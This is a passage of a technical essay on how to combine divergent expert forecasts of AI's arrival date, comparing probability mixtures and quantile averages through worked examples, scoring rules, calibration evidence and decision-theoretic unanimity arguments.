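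Some evidence suggests that this kind of disagreement is common. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Two experts could therefore agree on when a capability will arrive and still give very different dates for a milestone defined by economic change.

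### How far the two-camp picture holds

We can roughly test the picture by pooling one early forecast with one late one. We give equal weight to the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord describes and the LEAP median expert's forecast. Their milestones differ, but both concern cognitive work.

Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast puts 13% of its probability in the presidential term from 2033 to 2037, or a little over 3% per year. At half weight, this adds 1.6% per year to the pool, before counting the expert's forecast. The expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and puts a quarter of that in the 11 years from 2039 to 2050, which adds about 0.9% per year at half weight. Kokotajlo's forecast adds about 0.5% per year over the same period, for a total of 1.4%. The pool's density is therefore lower in the 2040s than in the mid-2030s, even though the expert's median date is 2050. On these averages,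 the pool has one peak in the late 2020s and a long tail.

If we replaced Kokotajlo's forecast with one that puts all its probability before 2033, the pool would probably have a trough in the early 2030s and a second, low peak of about 0.9% per year around the 2040s. After 2033, the pool would depend entirely on the expert's forecast, which has a higher density in the 2040s than its average before 2039. The second peak depends much more on how confident the forecasters with early dates are than on how late the others' dates are.

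So the answer depends on whom we pool. A mixture of someone as confident as Amodei and the median LEAP expert would have two peaks, but a mixture of everyone in the table would probably have one. Several forecasters have medians in the 2030s, and at least two of those who gave full distributions, Kokotajlo and Ord, have long right tails. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. The AI Futures Project's latest update may have made the two-camp picture more accurate, if its members have become more certain as well as moving their dates earlier.

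## Is the gap between camps real uncertainty or error?

Two camps may disagree because they hold rival theories of how AI will develop, or because some forecasters have guessed too early and others too late. If one of the theories is right, AI should arrive near one camp's dates or the other's, and the mixture assigns probability to both. If forecasters have instead erred on both sides of the true date, averaging their dates should cancel some of the errors.

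Howerton and colleagues argue that the distinction between real uncertainty and error should decide the pooling method when nobody can check the methods against past results. They study epidemics, where officials often have to act before the data come in, and forecasters of AI's arrival have the same problem in a more extreme form. Howerton and colleagues think a mixture suits forecasts that each describe a possible future, while a quantile average suits forecasts that are noisy samples from one underlying distribution. Mixing forecasts that differ only by noise exaggerates the probability of extreme outcomes, and averaging the quantiles of forecasts based on rival theories understates it.

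### A simulated epidemic

Howerton and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated outbreak in a population of 1,000. Four models with different infection rates forecast total cases in a year. In one version, two models assume that immunity lasts, and the other two assume it wears off after 26 weeks on average. If immunity lasts, there can be at most 1,000 cases. If it wears off, the disease either dies out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or keeps circulating, with 1,500 to 2,000.

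The mixture of the four forecasts had a peak in each of those ranges. The quantile average also had two peaks, because some of the individual forecasts did, but its second peak was between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, in the gap between the two likely outcomes. The researchers then simulated thousands of outcomes and scored each pool on how much probability it assigned near each one. The mixture scored better on 84% of them.

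The same models also forecast the number of cases in the worst week. Fading immunity has little effect on that number because the largest wave comes first, so the forecasts differed mainly because the models used different infection rates. The quantile average did better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true infection rate was the average of the four models' rates.

The simulation illustrates the idea but barely tests it, because the outcomes came from the same assumptions as the models. Immunity always lasted or wore off as one pair of models predicted, whereas AI forecasters could all be wrong about what matters. But the simulation shows that the same forecasters' predictions may need to be pooled differently for different questions. For example, AI forecasters might disagree about when machines will do every job because they hold rival theories, but disagree about next year's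 benchmark scores only because their estimates are noisy.

### What each method takes for granted

The mixture assumes that one of the camps is roughly right, including about its own uncertainty. If the long camp had the right theory but its dates were ten years too late, the mixture in the two-camp example would still give 2041 a probability of only 1.1%.

The quantile average assumes that forecasters are wrong about where the curve should be centred but right, on average, about how wide it should be. This is hard to believe in the two-camp example. If the right centre is 2041, the short camp missed it by ten years while reporting a standard deviation of two years, so its reported uncertainty is a poor guide to how wide the pooled forecast should be.

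Two camps are also too few for their errors to cancel well. Suppose the camps' central dates, 2031 and 2051, are independent draws from a distribution around the right central date. The standard estimate of that distribution's variance is half the squared difference between the two dates, or 20²/2 = 200. The average of two draws has half that variance, 100, so 2041 is uncertain by about 10 years. Adding the quantile average's variance of 25 gives a total of 125, or a standard deviation of 11.2 years.

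That is almost as wide as the mixture, whose standard deviation is 11.6. An estimate from two draws is very rough, but this one suggests that the quantile average is much too narrow even if the whole gap is error. Someone who took the error view seriously would draw one broad hump around 2041. A normal curve of that width would give a 35% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2046, compared with 68% for the quantile average and 12% for the mixture.

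More forecasters would narrow the hump if their errors were independent. But people in the same camp often read the same arguments and talk to one another, so a hundred of their forecasts may be only as informative as a few independent ones.

### How to tell theories from noise

The most direct way to find out is to ask forecasters about the theories as well as the dates. Each could give the probability that present methods are enough to reach the milestone, a date if they are, and a date if they aren't. If the camps' dates are similar under each assumption and only the probabilities differ, the gap comes from rival theories. If their dates still differ under the same assumption, the gap comes from something else, such as different definitions or error.

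In the first case, averaging dates would be a mistake even if the forecasters were noisy. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will arrive in 2031 if present methods are enough and in 2051 if they aren't. One gives a 90% chance that they are enough and the other gives 10%. Those two numbers could well be noisy estimates of the same probability. Averaging them gives a 50% chance of each date, which is the mixture. The quantile average gives 10% to 2031, 10% to 2051 and 80% to 2041, a date both forecasters consider impossible. It does so because at every probability level between 10% and 90%, one forecaster's date is 2031 and the other's is 2051.

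Averaging dates can help if forecasters make errors about a date, but if they make errors about which theory is true, they should average probabilities instead.

Asking the same question in different ways can also help show whether a gap is error. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, those asked for dates expected AI much sooner than those asked for probabilities. No theory of AI explains why its arrival date should depend on how the question is asked, so it is reasonable to average the two sets of answers.

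Independent errors usually leave more forecasters near the middle than at either end, so two tight clusters with few forecasters in between are evidence against independent error. The clusters aren't evidence against shared error, because everyone in a camp may have made the same mistake.

Sometimes one person shows signs of both real uncertainty and error. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debated AI's arrival date with Abram, who gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving AI by 2029. Abram admitted to being strongly influenced by whoever they had talked to most recently. Their median date for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with some people and less than ten years away after conversations with others. That looks like noise, but it moves Abram between two positions instead of scattering the answers around a middle one. Averaging the answers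 could give a date that neither set of arguments supports.

Howerton and colleagues mention a compromise for forecasts that fall into groups with similar assumptions: using one pooling method within the groups and another across them. Suppose the long camp has three members, whose forecasts are normal curves with means of 2043, 2051 and 2059 and standard deviations of 8 years. Averaging their dates gives the long camp's curve from the two-camp example, while averaging their probabilities would increase the standard deviation to 10.3 years. We could then combine the two camps in a mixture.

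This seems sensible if forecasters disagree about whether present methods are enough. But the groups should be based on people's theories rather than their dates, because sorting by date would produce an early group and a late group even if the dates differed only by chance.

### Early or late, but not in between

A trough means AI is less likely to arrive in a middle year than in an earlier or later one. In the two-camp example, neither camp believes this, because each camp's curve has a single peak. The trough describes what someone should expect if they don't know which camp is right.

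An individual can also hold this view. They might think that present methods and fast-growing computing power will probably produce AI within a few years. But companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing so quickly, so if AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, growth in computing power will slow and progress will depend on a new idea. This reasoning clearly supports an early peak, but it less clearly supports a second one.

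To check, we can use the hazard rate, which is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. If f is the density, S the survival probability and h the hazard rate, then f = hS. S falls over time, so the density falls even if the hazard rate stays the same. Since S falls at the rate hS, the slope of the density is

f′ = S(h′ − h²),

where h′ is the slope of the hazard rate. The density therefore rises only when the hazard rate grows by more than h² per year. If the hazard rate is 5%, it has to grow by more than a quarter of a percentage point each year. A hazard rate that drops when computing growth slows, and then stays level, gives an early peak and a long tail.

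Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that present methods are enough, in which case they expect AI on the short camp's dates. Otherwise AI needs one new idea, and each year from 2027 has the same chance of producing it until someone has it, with an average wait of 24 years. The forecast has a single peak, around 2031. Its density then keeps falling, to about 1.5% per year in 2037 and 0.8% in 2051.

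If AI needs several new ideas, one after another, a second peak emerges only gradually as the number of ideas grows. Two ideas that take an average of 12 years each still produce no second peak. With three that average 8 years each, the density falls to 1.5% per year in the late 2030s and then rises to a very slight peak of 1.7% in 2043. The long camp's curve in the two-camp example would match a wait for nine ideas that average about 2.7 years each.

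A clear second peak is therefore more plausible for someone who thinks AI lacks many things than for someone waiting for one breakthrough. Tsvi seems closer to the first view, arguing that a strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas" and that people have found few of them. Abram replied that AI doesn't need to match humans at everything. It might only need the abilities that speed up AI research, because it could then help find the remaining ideas. If Abram is right, later ideas would come faster than earlier ones, so the second peak would move earlier and could merge with the first.

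A second peak could also arise if most researchers kept working on present methods until those had clearly failed, and started looking for the single missing idea only in 2038. The density would jump that year from almost nothing to about 2% per year, then decline. But this peak would come in the middle of the decade that is unlikely under the two-camp mixture.

The mixture in that example implies a much stronger claim about the hazard rate, which is about 14% per year in the early 2030s, 1.4% in 2037, 10% in 2051 and 22% in 2061. An individual would need a reason to expect AI to become so much more likely around the middle of the century. The belief that either present methods work or we need a breakthrough isn't enough. The published forecasts that Ord compared, which have early peaks and long right tails, fit that belief better than a curve with two peaks does.

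### Two camps as two measurements

Even someone who thinks that the gap is entirely error can end up with two peaks. Imagine an outsider who has no opinion about AI's arrival date and treats 2031 and 2051 as two measurements of it. The outsider considers the measurements equally reliable and their errors independent, and starts with a flat prior, meaning that every date seems equally likely before the camps report. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a date t is then proportional to

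g(2031 − t) × g(2051 − t),

where g(e) is the density of an error of size e.

If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the result is a normal curve with a mean of 2041 and a standard deviation of σ/√2. It has one peak however far apart the camps are, and its width doesn't depend on the distance between them. (If the outsider instead trusted the camps' own standard deviations, the single peak would be at 2032, as in the logarithmic pool.)

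The answer is different if errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a hump in the middle like a normal curve but much heavier tails. Half of all errors are smaller than the distribution's scale, s. If s is 5 years, about one error in eight is larger than 25 years. With a normal distribution that also had half its errors below 5 years, fewer than one in a thousand would be that large.

If forecast errors have heavy tails, one camp being badly wrong can be more likely than both being moderately wrong. A Cauchy distribution with scale s gives an error of size e a density proportional to 1/(1 + (e/s)²). If AI arrives in 2041, both camps are wrong by 10 years, and with s = 5 years the product of the two densities is proportional to 1/(5 × 5) = 1/25. If AI arrives in 2031, one camp is exactly right and the other is wrong by 20 years, so the product is proportional to 1/(1 × 17) = 1/17. The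 outsider should consider 2031 about one and a half times as likely as 2041.

More generally, if the camps are 2a years apart, setting the slope to zero puts the peaks √(a² − s²) years on either side of the midpoint. There are two peaks only if the gap is greater than 2s. With a = 10 and s = 5, the peaks are 8.7 years from 2041, near 2032 and 2050. With s = 12, there is only one peak, at 2041.

| Errors the outsider expects | Peaks | Arrival 2036–2046 |
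|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 2041 | 52% |
| Double exponential, standard deviation 10 | Flat from 2031 to 2051 | 37% |
| Cauchy, scale 12 | 2041 | 31% |
| Cauchy, scale 5 | 2032 and 2050 | 28% |

The two Cauchy rows have different numbers of peaks but give almost the same probability to the middle decade. The dip in the last row is fairly shallow, from 4.0% per year at the peaks to 2.5% in 2041. The flat prior leaves about 7% of that forecast's probability before 2027, and a better prior would rule those dates out.

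Statisticians have long known that the choice of error distribution matters here. In *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, Lindley (1983) considered how to combine several people's means and standard deviations for an unknown quantity. The usual method, least squares, assumes normal errors. Lindley showed the advantages of using t-distributions instead. A t-distribution with one degree of freedom (ν = 1) is the Cauchy, and it approaches the normal as ν increases. For two equally reliable measurements with t-distributed errors, the calculation above gives two peaks if the gap is greater than 2s√ν. With s = 5 and a gap of 20 years, there are two peaks only if ν is less than 4.

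Bordley, of the University of Michigan, found in 2026 that a Bayesian combination of Cauchy forecasts can have a bell shape, a flat top or several peaks. When the forecasts are moderately spread out, the combination is bell-shaped only if there is an odd number of them. In the case above, adding a third forecast centered on 2041 would turn the two peaks into one.

Adding forecasters to each camp has the opposite effect. With s = 5 and ten forecasters at each date, the density in 2041 would be about 1% of its height at the peaks. An eleventh forecaster at 2031 would then make the early peak about 14 times as tall as the late one. These results depend heavily on the assumption that forecasters' errors are independent. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found a modest dependence between experts in how close they come to the truth, and the dependence could well be stronger among people who chose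 a camp after hearing the same arguments.

*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports clear evidence that people's errors have fat tails, based on 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts. The researchers fitted a family of curves whose shape parameter is 2 for the normal distribution and 1 for the double exponential, which has a sharp point and heavier tails. Most of the fitted values were between 0.9 and 1.6.

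In this family, the outsider's forecast has a single peak at 2041 for any value above 1, however far apart the camps are. At exactly 1, it is flat between the camps, and below 1 it has peaks at 2031 and 2051. Most of the range from 0.9 to 1.6 is above 1, so errors of this kind would usually give one peak, even though their tails are heavier than a normal distribution's.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, describes the errors in experts' point forecasts as very fat-tailed and warns that averages of such forecasts may not converge. In the extreme case of Cauchy errors, the average of a thousand independent errors is as spread out as a single error. If the forecasters' errors were like this, averaging the camps' dates would not reduce the error, however many forecasters took part.

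The error view supports a single peak if both camps are likely to be moderately wrong, as with most of the fitted curves in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*. But it can support two peaks if one camp is likely to have made a very large mistake. That seems quite possible for AI, because a mistaken belief about whether present methods are enough could shift a forecast by decades.

### Whether to combine the camps at all

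Some analysts prefer not to combine the judgments of experts who have different models of the world. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, says that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and suggests that decision-makers may do better to keep such judgments separate and analyse the effects of each.

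Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, gives similar advice about clinical trials. Penn's software measures how much two experts' distributions overlap, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. If the overlap is low, Penn warns, pooling may hide a real disagreement that the experts' report should show separately. For two normal curves, the measure is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

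The two-camp example scores 0.16. By the same formula, the two clinicians in Penn's pooling example score about 0.79. Differences in confidence also lower the score, so the two camps would score only 0.69 even if they agreed on the central date.

One argument for keeping the camps' forecasts separate is that the share of forecasters in a camp isn't the probability that the camp is right. If a survey weights forecasters equally and 60 of 100 belong to the short camp, the mixture gives that camp's theory a weight of 60%. Inviting a different hundred people could change that weight without any new evidence about AI. Another is that someone who sees only the mixture's 12% for 2036–2046 can't tell how far apart the camps' own figures were.

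More surveys won't necessarily help. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating expert judgments as an easy substitute for doing the science. If the camps disagree about whether present methods are enough, we should learn more from research on that question than from another thousand forecasts.

But someone who has to choose one plan still needs to weight the camps. Suppose a project costs 30% of what it will be worth if AI arrives by 2035, and is worth nothing otherwise. The short camp gives a 98% chance of arrival by 2035 and would fund the project, while the long camp gives 2% and would not. Funding it maximizes expected value only if the short camp's weight is at least about 29%. Anyone who accepts or rejects the project on those grounds has implicitly taken a position on the weight. Some decision rules use a range of weights instead of one number, but someone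 still has to choose the range.

An organisation that only publishes forecasts doesn't have this problem because it can show the two camps' curves separately and explain the theory behind each. Readers can then mix the curves using whatever weights they find reasonable.

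## Which pooled forecast would score better?

Once AI arrives, we can score each pooled forecast against the actual date. In the two-camp example, the mixture scores better if AI arrives close to either camp's central date, and the quantile average scores better if AI arrives well between them. Until then, which forecast we should expect to score better depends on how likely each case is and how large the difference in scores would be.

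### Two ways to score a date

The logarithmic score is the natural log of the forecast's density on the actual date, and higher is better. Doubling that density raises the score by ln 2, or about 0.69. Density on nearby dates does not affect the score.

The continuous ranked probability score, or ranked score for short, does take account of distance. Imagine drawing the forecast's cumulative curve F(t) beside the curve of someone who knew the actual date y, which jumps from zero to one on that date. The ranked score is the area under the squared gap between the two curves:

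CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt,

where 1{t ≥ y} is zero before the actual date and one from then on. Lower is better, and the unit is years. If a forecast puts all its probability on one date, its ranked score is simply the number of years by which it missed.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives an equivalent formula that is easier to use. The ranked score is the average distance between the actual date and a date drawn from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. If AI arrives in 2031, the quantile average scores 10.1 − 2.8 = 7.3 years.

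Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect to score best on average if they report what they really believe.

### Scores in the two-camp example

The table shows scores for the camps and the pools at three possible arrival dates. It also includes the broad hump (mean 2041, standard deviation 11.2 years) for someone who attributes the whole gap to error.

| | Log score: 2031 | 2041 | 2051 | Ranked score: 2031 | 2041 | 2051 |
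|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short camp | −1.6 | −14.1 | −51.6 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 18.9 |
| Long camp | −6.1 | −3.8 | −3.0 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Mixture | −2.3 | −4.5 | −3.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Quantile average | −4.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Broad hump | −3.7 | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The mixture beats the quantile average on both scores if AI arrives in 2031 or 2051, and loses on both if AI arrives in 2041. Of the three dates, 2041, which falls in the trough, gives the mixture its worst log score but its best ranked score. Any forecast gets its best ranked score when the event happens at the forecast's median, which for the mixture is 2035, on the edge of the trough. So the log score is the better test of whether the trough belongs in the forecast.

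The quantile average gets a better log score than the mixture only if AI arrives between about 2034 and 2049, and a better ranked score only if it arrives between about 2035 and 2050. The mixture gives a 21% chance of arrival between 2034 and 2049, while the quantile average gives 85%. Someone who believes either pool should therefore expect that pool to score better, as is always the case with a proper score.

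Wrongly choosing the quantile average lowers the score more than wrongly choosing the mixture, though. If the mixture describes the real chances, it will score about −3.4 on average and the quantile average will score −5.2, a difference of 1.8. If the quantile average describes them, it will score −3.0 and the mixture −4.2, a difference of 1.2. Someone who had to publish one of the two would therefore need to be about 60% confident in the quantile average before choosing it.

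The broad hump's penalty is only about 0.4 in either case. This suggests that the quantile average scores poorly mainly because it is narrow, not because it has a single peak.

### How far each pool can fall behind

An equal mixture never trails the better camp by more than ln 2 on the log score. Its density is the average of the camps' densities, and neither density can be negative, so

½f₁(t) + ½f₂(t) ≥ ½ × (the larger of f₁(t) and f₂(t)).

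Taking logs of both sides gives

mixture's log score ≥ better camp's log score − ln 2.

This holds for any date and any two forecasts. If AI arrives in 2051, the long camp scores −3.0 and the mixture −3.7, even though the short camp scores −51.6.

The quantile average has no such limit. If AI arrives in 2031, the quantile average scores 2.9 below the short camp. If the camps' means were 40 years apart instead of 20 and AI still arrived on the short camp's central date, the gap would be 8.9, because it grows with the square of the distance between the camps. The quantile average also falls far behind if AI arrives late. For an arrival in 2061, it scores −10.5, compared with −3.8 for the long camp and −4.5 for the mixture.

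Although the mixture offers protection, it can never beat the better camp on the log score, because an average of two densities can't exceed the larger one. The quantile average can score higher than both camps, and it does if AI arrives in 2041.

The limit also depends on the weights. If a camp has weight w, the mixture scores at most ln(1/w) below that camp's forecast, which is 2.3 for a camp with a tenth of the weight. In a pool of 100 equally weighted forecasters, the mixture could score as much as 4.6 below the best individual.

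The ranked score comes with a different guarantee. Krüger shows that the mixture's ranked score always equals the camps' average score minus a fixed amount that measures their disagreement. For two equally weighted camps, that amount is

¼ ∫ (F₁(t) − F₂(t))² dt,

or 3.6 years in the two-camp example. For 2031, the camps average 8.0 and the mixture scores 4.4. The improvement is 3.6 years whenever AI arrives.

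Taylor and Meng prove that the quantile average's ranked score is also never worse than the camps' average score. The improvement is 0.7 years if AI arrives in 2031 and 6.4 years if it arrives in 2041. They attribute the same guarantee for the log score to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, but that guarantee fails when the camps' forecasts differ this much in width. For arrival in 2031, the quantile average's log score is −4.5, which is worse than the camps' average of −3.9.

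### Why a mixture can be too wide

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. For example, the truth should fall below the forecaster's 10% quantile about 10% of the time. Mixing calibrated forecasts produces one that is too wide to be calibrated.

To see why, suppose we record, for many past forecasts, the cumulative probability each one gave at the actual outcome. If a forecaster is calibrated, their numbers are spread evenly between zero and one. The mixture's number is the average of the forecasters' numbers, and these averages bunch towards the middle unless the forecasters always agree. Too few outcomes then land in the mixture's tails. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove this for any number of forecasters and any positive weights, extending their earlier work on yes-or-no events.

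Yes-or-no events also show how averaging loses information. Suppose two people both give an event a 50% chance, and each then sees independent evidence that raises their probability to 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say 94%, since odds of 4 to 1 from each piece multiply to 16 to 1. Averaging the two probabilities still gives 80%.

Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, work out how much too wide the mixture is. Disagreement here means the variance between the forecasters' means. The forecasters' average squared error equals the squared error of the pooled mean plus this disagreement. So if their stated variances are right on average, we have

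expected squared error of the pooled mean = average stated variance − disagreement.

But the mixture's variance is the average stated variance *plus* the disagreement, so it is too large by twice the disagreement. Knüppel and Krüger suggest moving all the forecasts to a common mean before mixing them. This removes the disagreement from the variance and halves the excess.

Krüger proves that the quantile average is also miscalibrated when the forecasters are calibrated, and illustrates this with a simulation. The outcome is the sum of three signals and some noise, and each of three forecasters sees one signal. The pooled mean had an expected squared error of 2.83, but the quantile average had a variance of 3.5 and the mixture 4.17, so both were too wide. Their ranked scores were almost tied, at 0.95 for the quantile average and 0.96 for the mixture. A forecaster who saw all three signals would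 have scored 0.68, so getting the forecasters to share their evidence would have helped far more than changing the pooling method.

The quantile average also benefits when forecasters err in opposite directions. If two people are each as likely to guess too early as too late, and their errors are independent, the truth falls between their guesses half the time. This may help explain why, in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, the quantile average did better than the mixture on professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth, whether the mixture was too wide or too narrow.

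However, the quantile average doesn't always score better when the arrival date falls between the camps. In the two-camp example, the mixture gives about a 50% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2051, but more than half of that probability is on dates close enough to one camp's central date for the mixture to score better.

### Overconfident forecasters need the extra width

The calibration argument assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, and in the two-camp example they very probably aren't. The average variance within the camps is 34 and their disagreement is 100. If their variances were right on average and disagreement this large were typical, the pooled mean would have an expected squared error of 34 − 100 = −66, which is impossible.

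We can see the problem before AI arrives. If it arrives in year t, the average of the two camps' squared errors is (t − 2041)² + 100. That is at least 100 whatever the date, about three times what the camps' own variances imply. If AI arrives in 2035, both camps will be wrong by two of their own standard deviations. If it arrives in any other year, at least one camp will be wrong by more. A calibrated forecaster is wrong by two standard deviations or more only about 5% of the time, so one such miss could be bad luck, but it would be strange to expect one in advance.

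By the same arithmetic, many of the experts on the LEAP panel are probably overconfident. Across the panel's questions, disagreement made up 51% of the variation and the experts' own uncertainty 49%. If their stated variances were right on average, the expected squared error of their pooled mean would again be negative, though only slightly, which is impossible. Even an expected error of zero would be surprising, since it would require a perfect pooled mean.

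When individual forecasts are too narrow, the mixture's extra width can correct for this. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why mixtures do well in practice.

The best evidence comes from *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, in which Cooke compared pools across 49 studies carried out since 2006. The studies asked 530 experts about quantities in their own fields, including 580 test questions whose true answers were known. Only 26% of the experts passed a standard statistical test of whether the truth fell in their ranges as often as it should. (Passing means that the test didn't reject their accuracy at the 5% level.)

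| Test of the pooled forecast, 49 studies | Equal-weight mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at the 5% level | 2 | 28 |
| Rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 | 15 |

The quantile average therefore failed in more than half the studies, and badly in almost a third. Its central estimates were also less accurate, with a typical error of 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the mixture's median.

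These tests don't reward a forecast for being narrow, so they favour the mixture. Cooke also calculated a combined score that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, which is higher for narrower forecasts. The average score was 0.15 for the mixture and 0.14 for the quantile average. But much of the quantile average's score came from a few studies in which it did very well, and the mixture scored higher in about two thirds of all the studies.

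In two of the studies, some experts gave ranges that didn't overlap. The quantile average easily passed the test in one, on earnings and IQ, but failed it badly in the other, on oil. The experts' average informativeness was nearly the same in both studies, so the difference came from where the true answers lay. Cooke concluded that nobody could have predicted the failure without knowing those answers.

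### From many forecasts to one date

No pooling method consistently wins in tests on repeated forecasts. When Taylor and Meng scored 74 weeks of forecasts of US Covid deaths, the quantile average did 5.5% better than the mixture for the national total but worse for the states. When Shandross and colleagues tested influenza forecasts, the median of the forecasters' quantiles did best and the quantile average did worst. The mixtures came in between, but were too wide.

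The forecast horizon may matter more for AI. Shandross and colleagues report that simple mixtures tend to be too wide for short-term epidemic forecasts. They also report that a mixture without its most extreme values did best for longer-term Covid predictions, where the models were more overconfident. That favours the mixture for AI, although "longer-term" here means months, not decades.

The forecasters in most of these tests also disagree much less than the two camps do. When Knüppel and Krüger pooled two inflation forecasts over 170 quarters, removing the disagreement from the mixture changed its average log score by less than 0.02 at every horizon. In the two-camp example, the pools' log scores differ by about 2 if AI arrives in 2031 or 2041. A method that scores slightly better when forecasters nearly agree may not be the right one when they are 20 years apart.

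Krüger combined a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model of inflation and measured how much of the mixture's expected score came from disagreement. For forecasts of the current quarter, the share averaged 7%. A similar calculation with the ranked score gives a share of 56% for the two-camp example. In Krüger's data, the share came close to that only twice, reaching 47% in late 2008 and 52% in spring 2020.

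In both of those quarters, inflation turned out close to the survey's forecast, not halfway between the survey's and the model's. The survey's participants knew about the financial crisis and the pandemic, while the model had only data from earlier quarters. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but they are the closest parallel in these tests to a wide split between camps.

Inflation forecasters also learn every quarter how accurate they were, so they can correct a habit of being too confident or too late. Analysts can test several pools against this record and keep the best. No such record exists for AI's arrival, because each milestone arrives only once. Howerton and colleagues point out that a single outcome makes it hard to tell whether a forecast was calibrated.

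Even the actual date will be fairly weak evidence about the pooling methods. If AI arrives in 2031, the mixture will have given that date about nine times the density that the quantile average did. If it arrives in 2041, the quantile average will have given that date about seven times the mixture's density. In either case we would learn which pool did better this time, but a different pair of camps could easily have produced the opposite result.

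We can test the forecasters' confidence before AI arrives. Cooke's studies did this by asking experts questions with known answers, and AI forecasters have made many predictions about benchmarks, investment and revenue that we can now check. If the truth fell outside their 80% ranges much more than 20% of the time, we should want a wider pooled forecast for the arrival date too. Such a test couldn't show whether AI will arrive between the camps' predicted dates, because forecasters can be overconfident about next year's benchmarks whether or not one camp has the right theory.

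## Can a pooled forecast recommend what both camps reject?

A planner who relies on the quantile average can end up choosing something that both camps consider a waste of money. This can't happen with the mixture, as long as everyone wants the same thing and the choice is between fixed plans. Planners therefore have a reason to prefer the mixture no matter when AI arrives.

### A programme for the middle decade

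Suppose a programme costs 40 and pays 100 if AI arrives between 2036 and 2046, but nothing otherwise. It might be an emergency reserve that takes ten years to build and expires ten years later. The expected payoff is 100 times the probability of arrival in that decade. The short camp expects 0.6 and the long camp expects 24, so both would refuse to pay 40. A planner who used the mixture would expect 12 and also refuse, but a planner who used the quantile average would expect 68 and buy the programme. At any cost between 24 and 68, a planner using the quantile average would buy a programme that both camps reject.

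The argument against the quantile average has four premises:

1. Everyone agrees on what the programme is worth at each possible arrival date.
2. A planner should choose the option with the highest expected value under the pooled forecast.
3. If every forecaster prefers one option to another, the pooled forecast should too. This is the unanimity condition.
4. Both camps prefer refusing the programme to buying it, but the quantile average ranks buying it higher.

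If all four are true, the planner should not use the quantile average. Nobody can dispute the arithmetic, so most of the debate is about the unanimity condition.

### Why a mixture respects unanimity

Let v(t) be an option's value if AI arrives at date t. Its expected value under the mixture is

∫ v(t)[w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t)] dt = w₁ ∫ v(t)f₁(t) dt + w₂ ∫ v(t)f₂(t) dt,

which is the weighted average of the camps' expected values. Now let v(t) be the *difference* in value between two options. If both camps expect that difference to be positive, its weighted average is positive too, so the mixture ranks the options as the camps do.

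The proof requires each camp's weight to be the same at every date. If we trusted the short camp about early dates and the long camp about late ones, we would get a 99% chance of arrival before 2036 and a 73% chance of arrival after 2046, which add up to 172%. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, reports that early proposals to weight experts differently for each event failed because they didn't produce well-defined probabilities.

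Conversely, if a pooled forecast isn't a mixture of the camps' forecasts, there is always a bet that both camps expect to lose money on but that has a positive expected profit under the pooled forecast. The payoff can even be a forecast's accuracy score. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), for any pool that isn't a mixture, there is an alternative that every forecaster expects to be more accurate.

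In the two-camp example, the mixture is one such alternative to the quantile average. The short camp expects a log score of −2.8 from the mixture and −4.6 from the quantile average, while the long camp expects −4.1 and −5.8. If the camps had to publish one of the two pools, both would choose the mixture.

### Forecasters who want different things

Unanimity is much less convincing when people have opposed aims. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85% sure of winning, so both expect to gain. But one will get 1 and the other −5, so the total is −4 whoever wins.

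Bets about AI work similarly. Suppose a member of each camp stakes 100 on whether AI arrives by 2041, and each pays a broker 5. Both expect a profit, but together they are certain to lose 10. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose that agreement should count only if a single belief could justify the choice for everyone. This bet fails that test because no belief about AI's arrival date could make both sides worth taking.

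When the camps share aims, any choice they agree on passes that test, because either camp's forecast would justify it for everyone. Their refusal of the 2036–2046 programme therefore passes.

If people differ in both their beliefs and their values, unanimity can also demand too much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) credits Hylland and Zeckhauser, and later Mongin, with showing that a planner who maximizes expected value and respects every unanimous preference must then become a kind of dictatorship, following one person's views. To avoid this, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that the planner's probabilities must still be a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities. (Their basic theorem allows negative weights, which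 stronger conditions rule out.)

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

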